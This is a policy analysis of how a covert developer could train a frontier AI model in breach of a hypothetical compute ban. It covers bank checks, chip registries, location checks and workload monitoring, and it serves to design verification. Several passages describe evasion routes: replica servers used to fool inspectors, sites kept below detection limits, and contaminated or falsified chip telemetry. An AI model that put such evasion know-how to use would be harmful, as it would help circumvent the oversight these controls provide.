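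Investors come closest to asking about covert training, because they want to know what their money has produced. A covert developer could not sell its forbidden model openly without someone asking how it was trained, so its investors would see research spending but no product. Some would demand an explanation, and the managers would have to deceive them or tell them the truth. This could be a serious obstacle in a small company with a few large investors, who often sit on the board and see monthly figures.

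Investors in larger companies see much coarser figures. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The discrepancy caused a controversy, which shows that investors and journalists do check revenue. But it also shows how imprecise the figures can be, since the difference was about ten times the rent for even the largest run in the table, which is about $2 billion. Dina notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes their accounts harder to compare.

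How much of a company's finances outsiders can see depends on the type of company. A publicly traded company has to publish audited accounts, and one that plans to list must do so beforehand. Anthropic first disclosed its results for the third quarter of 2026 in the filing for its listing. A private company with outside investors shows its accounts to them but rarely to the public. OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 became known through a leak, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

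If a company pays for everything from its own profits, the tax authority may be the only outsider that sees its accounts, and it mainly checks whether the costs are genuine business costs. In the United States, such a company often needs no audit. Britain requires private companies to file yearly accounts on a public register, but these do not break down research by project. DeepSeek began as this kind of company in 2023, with money from the hedge fund its founder ran.

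### Heavy losses are normal in AI

The revenue objection is much weaker because honest AI companies do not usually earn more than they spend. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, and Dina reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. In the second quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and lost $10.1 billion.

The rent for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.01% of OpenAI's third-quarter costs, and the rent for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 10%. OpenAI's costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters, twice the rent for the largest run. Someone who saw only these totals could not have told whether a $2 billion run contributed to the increase.

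Investors have accepted such losses so far. OpenAI used up $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026 but still held $73 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. It was raising more money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A large loss is therefore weak evidence that an AI company is hiding something.

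Smaller companies also compete for compute. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis attributes a 40% rise in H100 rental prices partly to newly funded AI companies and to the growing use of free models that anyone can run. By February 2026, H100s available without a contract had sold out. A young company that spent most of its investors' money on chips would have looked like many others.

But OpenAI is an extreme example. Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million in the same quarter, on revenue of $16.96 billion. If more AI companies approach a profit, heavy losses will become rarer and therefore more informative.

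An agreement would also change how much companies normally spend. Today's losses come from a period in which nothing limits training, and much of the money goes on research that a strict agreement would forbid. Honest companies would stop spending it, so a covert developer that kept its old research budget would stand out. This effect would be strongest under the lowest threshold, combined with the limits on research that Scher and colleagues want. But a low threshold also makes the violation cheap. If a company still served hundreds of millions of users, its compute bill would be so large that an additional $8 million would not be noticeable.

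### Where the cost does stand out

The objection holds when the project is large relative to the company. The next table divides the hypothetical project costs above, including salaries, by a company's annual revenue. The largest company's revenue is $40 billion, roughly four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

| Annual revenue | 10²⁴ FLOP ($58 million) | 10²⁵ FLOP ($132 million) | 10²⁶ FLOP ($870 million) | 10²⁷ FLOP ($8.2 billion) |
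|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 116% | 264% | 1,700% | 16,500% |
| $500 million | 12% | 26% | 174% | 1,650% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 3% | 17% | 165% |
| $40 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 21% |

Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the cost of training would expose or exclude almost everyone except the largest technology companies. A company with $5 billion in revenue would have to spend more than a year's revenue, and it could not raise the rest without giving lenders or investors some explanation. The largest companies could afford a run, and a high threshold would also give them a legitimate reason for heavy spending, since they could lawfully train models just below the limit. A permitted run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly as much as a forbidden run of 10²⁷.

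Under a ban at 10²⁴, cost is much less likely to give a developer away. A company with $500 million in revenue could pay for the project out of an ordinary research budget. The expense would visibly strain the finances of only quite small companies, and many of them already rely on investors' money, so their accounts would look odd in most industries but not in AI.

For these small companies, the investors matter more than the ratio. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a few attentive backers would have to account every month for a project larger than its annual revenue to people who could stop funding it. If one rich founder who wanted the forbidden model owned the same company, the ratio in the table would be just as high, but nobody with a right to see the accounts would object.

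## Which covert developers pass unnoticed and which do not

Several kinds of covert developer could escape both a bank's checks and an investor's questions, including a rich founder who owns a company outright. At least four others also have lawful money and a disclosed owner. Three more have something that AML rules direct banks to look for, such as criminal money or a concealed backer. No ban is in force yet, so these profiles combine what is known about each kind of organisation with guesses about how it would behave under one.

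### Developers with lawful money and a known owner

An established AI company could run an undeclared project on chips it has already declared to inspectors. Its payments for electricity, hardware and staff would stay the same, because the company would only be changing what some of its chips compute. Its bank would therefore be no more likely to flag it than an honest rival. Inspectors would have a better chance than the bank of detecting the project, because they could check what had run on the chips in a monitored facility.

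A cash-rich company in another industry would be more conspicuous. Its first large order for chips would differ from its usual payments, so bank software would probably raise an alert. Whether an analyst closed the alert would depend on how well AI suited the business. In 2025 the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that it was building a supercomputer with more than 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to help discover medicines. If another drug maker placed a similar order, its bank would have a ready explanation. The company would still have to hire some of the few people who can train a frontier model. A profitable drug maker or oil producer would also seem to have little reason to take the risk.

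A wealthy person could pay for a private laboratory. Banks ask rich clients where their wealth came from, and someone who had sold a software company could answer truthfully. The laboratory would be a new company with large bills and no customers. This might raise an alert, but many start-ups look the same, and the owner could openly admit to funding it. How many people could afford such a project depends on the compute threshold. The hypothetical $58 million project at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about 6% of a $1 billion fortune, while the $870 million project at 10²⁶ would cost 87%.

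A customer could also rent compute from a cloud provider and declare a plausible use, such as training software to read medical scans. The bank would see regular payments to a well-known supplier. Renting the compute for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, which is within the range of many ordinary cloud bills. A sudden increase in payments might raise an alert, but the rental contract would normally be enough to close it. The cloud provider is better placed than the bank to notice something odd because it meters how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

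### High-Flyer's change of use

DeepSeek is a lawful example of chips bought for one purpose and later used for another. High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2016, used machine learning to trade shares. In 2020 it built a computer called Fire-Flyer with about 1,100 graphics chips, at a reported cost of 200 million yuan (about $30 million). In 2021 it began work on Fire-Flyer 2, with a budget of 1 billion yuan (about $155 million). DeepSeek's engineers wrote in 2024 that Fire-Flyer 2 had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, though it may have had fewer at first.

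The United States did not restrict sales of the A100 to China until autumn 2022. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory for research on artificial general intelligence, and in July it became a separate company, DeepSeek. None of this was illicit. High-Flyer bought the computers, used them in its own business, and announced its new line of research publicly.

In 2021 a bank would have correctly seen a successful trading firm buying computers for trading. But Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2023 that the main reason for buying so many chips had been curiosity about what AI could do. A buyer may therefore have no settled purpose when it pays, in which case even an honest answer to a bank's questions would be a poor guide to how the chips will be used two years later.

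The A100 has about 30% of the H100's rated capacity, so 10,000 A100s amount to roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. At the training speed assumed for the cost estimates, a cluster of that size would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days and 10²⁵ in a little over three months. (DeepSeek trained its V3 model on newer chips.) If a trading firm that already owned a similar cluster broke a future ban, its bank would have no purchase to examine. The firm would still have to keep the cluster out of the control regime or deceive the inspectors about its use.

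Most owners of large computers could not develop language models as High-Flyer did. High-Flyer already employed people who built machine learning systems, and it still had to recruit more.

### Developers that banks have a reason to notice

A criminal group would have to get its proceeds into the banking system before it could pay most chip suppliers or cloud providers. Its bank would ask where the money came from, and large sums are harder to explain. An alert is fairly likely, although criminals often get past these checks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the money criminals laundered.

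A criminal group also has no clear reason to train a frontier model when it could misuse an existing one for much less. North Korea has a stronger motive because it is a state with weapons programmes, which it funds partly through theft. The $1.5 billion it stole from ByBit would have covered the hypothetical project at 10²⁶ FLOP, but North Korea would still have needed intermediaries to turn stolen cryptocurrency into chips.

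A sanctioned buyer that paid in its own name would probably set off name-screening software, so a buyer that expected this would have to act through someone else. This applies mainly to buyers under financial sanctions, which forbid banks to deal with listed people and organisations. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what exporters may sell to a company, but does not in itself stop a bank from holding the company's account.

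A front company for a restricted state has to explain who its customers are and who is sending it money. Prosecutors say smugglers obtained $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary that looked like a data centre operator. Such an intermediary is much harder to spot than a realty company like Janford.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to break export controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

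Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro delivered the servers, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff grew concerned as the orders increased, so they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Because servers need buildings to house them, the staff could compare Company-1's orders with its data centre space. In response, the defendants allegedly provided false leases, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and filled warehouses with thousands of replica servers that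 did not work.

Some of the replicas reappeared for an inspection by the US Commerce Department in December 2025. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and test whether the equipment works.

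Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the charges against them remain allegations (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). A trial involving Liaw is due in 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026).

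Officials have not explained what first exposed the scheme. Super Micro received Justice Department subpoenas after Hindenburg Research published a critical report on it in August 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026). Hindenburg was a short seller, a firm that profits when a share price falls, and it criticized Super Micro for rehiring Liaw, among other things. Its report may have led investigators to the smuggling, but so might the compliance team's doubts or a source the government has not disclosed.

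### Whether bank reports exposed the smugglers

The payments for Super Micro's servers passed through financial institutions in New York, which would have seen a company in Southeast Asia paying an American manufacturer for its ordinary product. If Chinese buyers were sending money to Company-1, the evidence was more likely to be in Company-1's accounts abroad.

Prosecutors did not credit a bank report when they announced the Janford, Hao Global and Super Micro cases, but such reports are confidential, so the omission is weak evidence that none was used. The first two announcements mentioned wire transfers from China, so investigators had payment records, though they may have obtained them only after identifying the suspects.

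The restrictions on exports to Russia provide better evidence, which shows that bank reports can start an export case as well as support one. FinCEN quotes Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, as saying of banks' suspicious activity reports, "We have used these SARs to initiate investigations of export control violators". The department also used the reports to add companies to the Entity List. According to FinCEN, the reports that banks filed between June 2022 and July 2023 described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity.

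These banks were looking for concealed Russian buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security named advanced semiconductors among the technologies of concern when it announced the worldwide alert of 2023, so banks have had about three years to look for AI chip smuggling. They may have found some, but they would have noticed an unexplained intermediary or source of money, which an openly financed developer does not have.

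### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Governments have recently made it harder for Chinese companies to rent compute. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres abroad from letting these companies use chips remotely, even when shipping the same chips to China required a licence. This followed from a 2009 official opinion on cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

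The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this freedom from 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to export or pass on advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide significant compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them.

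"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed earlier, that many chips would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and almost 10²⁵ in a year. A Chinese company could therefore stay within the American limit and still exceed the lowest threshold proposed for an international agreement. The American rule has a different aim from such an agreement, since it is meant to slow Chinese companies' progress and allows American companies to train what they like.

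Data centres and chip exporters must carry out due diligence on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries. Like most AML checks, this focuses on who owns the customer, so it would not identify a French or Brazilian customer that rented chips for a forbidden training run.

One part of the rule does depend on purpose. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Developers train these systems on the same kinds of chips as language models, so a data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is actually training. The customer's description and line of business would not be enough to establish that.

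The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips to serve other customers and later starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence for the new service, even if it was not a party to the original export. American money-laundering law has no such provision. A compute agreement could include a similar duty to report a change of use. Honest companies would comply, and the authorities could prosecute dishonest ones for a false declaration, but only after discovering that the use had changed.

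### Comparison with Scher's threat actors

Scher considers three kinds of violator: covert state projects, established organisations that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. The AI company with an undeclared project belongs to the second kind. Scher suggests monitoring such organisations directly, and the financial evidence also supports this, since the authorities already know who they are.

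A covert state project is harder to classify. If the state works through a front company abroad, foreign banks may notice the company's funding or ownership. If the project is at home and uses domestic chips, other governments could learn almost nothing from its payments.

Scher's rogue researchers resemble the customer who rents compute, but on a smaller scale. Research that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so a university department or small company could buy them without attracting attention. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such researchers would be breaking a ban on research, and they would need far more chips to train a frontier model. A private laboratory is more worrying than a rogue academic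 working alone because a wealthy patron could pay for those chips.

In 2021, High-Flyer would not have fitted well into any of Scher's categories. It had thousands of chips and skilled staff, but the authorities would have regarded it as a trading firm. An agreement that monitored only recognised AI developers could overlook such companies, although a complete chip registry would include them.

### Whether criminal penalties would deter lawful firms

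A company might obey the law even if its bank would never notice a forbidden training run. Scher estimates that criminal penalties would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, partly because investors would withdraw. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

Penalties should have more effect on lawful companies than on other covert developers. A criminal group already accepts the risk of prison, and a hostile state has little to fear from foreign courts. But an AI company could lose its customers and its access to investors, and its managers could go to prison. Penalties should therefore have the most effect on many of the developers that banks are least likely to notice.

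How well a penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from a forbidden model if it goes undetected and to lose $5 billion if it is caught. On average, it would profit from breaking the law whenever the chance of being caught was below about 17%. If the chance were only 5%, the loss would have to exceed $19 billion to make breaking the law unprofitable. The example is invented and leaves out prison, which managers cannot pass on to shareholders, but it shows why heavy penalties cannot entirely replace detecting violations, especially if bank records contribute little to catching them.

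Large lawful companies sometimes take such risks. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Its purchases and payments gave no sign of this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Outsiders could test the cars because Volkswagen sold them, but a company could keep a forbidden model to itself. We cannot tell from this case how many other companies obeyed the rules because they feared punishment.

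The Super Micro case also shows that people within a company can act against its policy. Its compliance team was trying to enforce export controls while, according to prosecutors, a board member was helping to evade them. The 20-year maximum sentence for conspiring to violate these controls did not deter Sun, who has admitted doing so. An AI company might likewise officially obey an agreement while a few senior people ran a forbidden project, although they would need the company's chips and the silence of everyone who worked on it.

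Deterrence would also leave some well-funded covert effort in place. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025. One per cent of that is $190 million, more than the $132 million cost of the hypothetical 10²⁵ FLOP project. If the remaining effort worldwide were spread across many small groups, few could afford such a run, but a single determined company could.

### The profiles compared

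Among the developers that banks would miss, an established AI company is the most plausible because it already has the staff, the chips and a commercial motive. Repurposing chips is plausible for firms that resemble High-Flyer, and renting them is plausible if the threshold is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. A private laboratory would need a very rich backer who was unusually determined to break the law. Cash-rich companies from other industries and ordinary criminal groups are speculative cases, since neither has a clear reason to train a frontier model. The role of front companies and sanctioned buyers in chip smuggling is well documented, and prosecutors have accused them of obtaining chips illegally, but nobody has yet shown that one of them would train a model above a future threshold.

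The table gives a judgement, not a measurement, of how likely a bank alert would be.

| Profile | Origin of money | Owner | Declared purpose | Chance of a bank alert | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company with an undeclared project | Lawful | Disclosed | False | Same as for an honest rival | High |
| Cash-rich company in another industry | Lawful | Disclosed | False | High for a first large order, but often easy to explain | Speculative |
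| Wealthy person's private laboratory | Lawful | Disclosed | False | Moderate when the laboratory is new | Moderate, mainly at low thresholds |
| Customer renting compute | Lawful | Disclosed | False | Low | High at low thresholds |
| Company repurposing its own chips | Lawful | Disclosed | True at purchase, false later | Almost none after the purchase | High for firms with AI staff |
| Criminal group | Criminal | Usually hidden | False | Fairly high | Speculative, except for North Korea |
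| Sanctioned buyer | Lawful or criminal | Disclosed, or hidden behind an intermediary | True or false | High in its own name, lower through an intermediary | High for buying chips |
| Front company for a restricted state | Often concealed state money | Hidden | False | Moderate | High for buying chips |
| State project using domestic banks and chips | State budget | Hidden from other countries | False | Almost none that other governments would learn of | High for a few states |

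## Signals that could reveal what the compute is used for

A covert developer with lawful money and a known owner would probably pass its bank's checks, but it would still need chips, electricity, a building and skilled staff. Inspectors could find out where the world's AI chips are, check what the chips are computing, or hear about the project from someone who works on it. Locating the chips is the easiest of these, but it reveals the least about their purpose.

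### A registry of AI chips

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is installed. A registry is feasible because few companies make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

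Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s and one owner held them all, which is unlikely, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

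It is also easier to identify who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

A registry would help with companies that repurpose their chips, as High-Flyer did. The manufacturer's sales records would show that a trading firm owned 10,000 A100s, so inspectors could ask about the chips years later, even if nobody had thought the purchase strange at the time.

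### Checking that chips are where their owners say

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the registry. Visits are expensive, and owners may try to deceive inspectors, as when the alleged Super Micro smugglers set up replica servers for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper test, in which officials pick registered chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby office, such as an embassy. If a company had secretly sent a tenth of its chips abroad and officials asked for 30, the chance of picking at least one missing chip would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Owners already remove chips when they develop faults, and one American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips each year for this reason. The test is less useful for chips moved within the same country.

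Officials could also check locations remotely, using the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies, using a secret key built into it to prove its identity.
3. The landmark measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away.
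4. Several landmarks repeat the measurement, and the chip must be within range of all of them.

Real networks rarely run in straight lines, so the location estimate is rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a country and often a city, but not a building.

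Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software for the chips would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They rate the method's effectiveness "High" but acknowledge that a capable adversary could interfere with the measurements and that the method cannot follow chips in transit. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the checks' "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections.

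Location checks are already spreading because of export controls. Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts, though the two figures may not include the same kinds of chip.

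Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee passed it unanimously in March. The US chip industry's trade association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

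### Finding sites that nobody has declared

A developer might also keep its chips out of the registry. Inspectors would then have to find the building that houses them, either from overhead images or through its electricity supply.

Satellites can spot large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents turns nearly all of its 10 megawatts into heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

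Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A data centre with about 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital or an office block, and one with 100 has no distinguishing features outside the building.

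Electricity companies could look for customers whose consumption is high and almost constant day and night. At 10 megawatts, the candidates include an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, as well as cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, so an investigator could plausibly check them all. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount.

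The next table compares these detection limits with the time a site would need to reach each compute threshold at the training speed assumed in the cost estimates.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | High | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
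| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

The compute threshold for a ban on training runs would matter as much for physical detection as for cost. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, an undeclared site would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents to break the ban within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can find. If it were 10²⁴, about 80 would be enough, and neither satellites nor electricity records would be likely to reveal the site.

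These limits could be too high or too low. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

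Nuclear inspectors have had similar trouble detecting undeclared work. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since used a much broader range of information about each country.

### Why location reveals little about a declared owner

An established AI company would pass all of these checks even if it trained a forbidden model. Its chips would be in the registry, its data centres would be where it said they were, and its electricity bills would be as large as expected. Checking the chips' location wouldn't expose a customer who rents compute either, because the chips belong to the cloud provider and stay in the provider's building.

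Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article argues against the Chip Security Act, and its claim that tracking is infeasible at scale now looks too strong, given what Nvidia is doing. But however accurate tracking becomes, a chip's location won't show what the chip is used for.

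Location checks are still useful against a declared owner. If inspectors knew where all of a company's chips were, the company would have to train any forbidden model on chips they could examine. A complete registry would also clear many owners immediately, since a company with 50 H100s would need at least about a year and a half to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Checking what a set of chips has computed is called workload verification. The chip-hour accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose is a form of it that resembles bookkeeping:

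1. The data centre keeps a log of every job, including the chips it used, how long it ran and what it was for.
2. Inspectors compare the log with independent measurements, such as power use and network traffic.
3. They re-run a sample of the jobs to see whether the log describes them correctly.
4. They add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained and check that these are too few for a forbidden run.

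The size of the training run that inspectors can rule out depends on the size of the company. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and inspectors can explain 95% of those hours. The other 4.4 million could have performed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁴.

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chip-hours on 100,000 chips to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a million chips and a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for about 99.99%. Chips break down, sit idle and repeat failed jobs, so no log is likely to be that accurate. The largest AI companies, which have the staff and the motive for a covert run, would therefore be the hardest to clear under a low threshold. Inspectors would need to recognise forbidden work while it was running as well as add up the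 hours afterwards.

### Recognising training from outside

During inference, when a model is in use, chips only calculate its answer. During training, they also work backwards from each error to determine how to adjust the weights, which adds about twice as many operations as calculating the answer. They repeat this cycle thousands or millions of times. Training therefore leaves a pattern in a chip's power and memory use that can be observed without looking at the data.

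Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognise this pattern. They collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models. The program correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others.

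At these error rates, testing each of the 10,000 large buyers of compute in the invented example once would, on average, flag all five covert developers and about 306 honest buyers. A flagged buyer would have about a 1.6% chance of being covert, roughly 30 times the 0.05% chance after a bank alert that responds equally to covert and honest firms. But this assumes that honest buyers do no training. In practice many would train small models lawfully, and the program recognises training without measuring whether the whole run exceeds a threshold. Inspectors would have to compare the training it found with the training that the company had declared.

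Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own program over five rounds, improving it each time. Against unfamiliar kinds of disguise, it was right 92% to 95% of the time on average, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases. An owner who controls the hardware might also falsify the readings the method depends on, so the chips would need built-in protection against tampering.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an external sensor by clamping a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a program only on permitted work, and it flagged anything else, so nobody has to guess in advance how a covert developer will disguise a forbidden run. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, after a median delay of three seconds.

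A probe would also help when a company changes what it uses its chips for after buying them. A bank checks the purpose when the customer pays, but a probe would keep checking for as long as the chips ran.

The method depends on a complete and uncontaminated recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record something the company legitimately does, the alarm goes off constantly and they soon notice the mistake. If the company contaminates the recording, the alarm may not go off during real training. Inspectors can partly guard against this by running known training work and checking that the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind of contamination.

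False alarms may be a bigger problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for a single chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably combine readings from many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has shown that this works in a real data centre. Kimpson used a small model on one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips at a time. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it.

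In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power use if the opponent was a well-resourced state. These experiments are more encouraging, but the methods have not yet been tested against such an opponent.

### Watching the network and re-running the work

Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions (inference) can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. This would be enough for inference but would make training across many groups inefficient. They consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code.

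Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on each link between the data centre and the outside world to capture everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors could then replay the recorded inputs in a separate facility and check that the outputs match. The devices would make it difficult to take a finished model out unnoticed, though they would not stop forbidden training inside the building. Further devices between the chips could capture data from the computation itself.

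Inspectors could check for a false log most directly by re-running declared work, and they would need only a small sample. Suppose a company disguises a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP as permitted work in a year's log for 10,000 chips, so that about 8% of the log is false. If inspectors re-run 36 equal pieces chosen at random, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.92³⁶) of picking at least one false piece. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would make up about 0.8% of the log, so they would have to re-run about 370 pieces for the same chance.

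This calculation assumes that a false entry always fails the test. But even honest training seldom produces exactly the same numbers when repeated, because companies speed it up in ways that change the order of operations. Forcing identical results would slow the chips down. *OVIG* (2026) instead proposes comparing gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step of training, and accepting differences as small as those between honest runs. The method is meant for customers checking a company that trains a model for them, but inspectors would face a similar problem.

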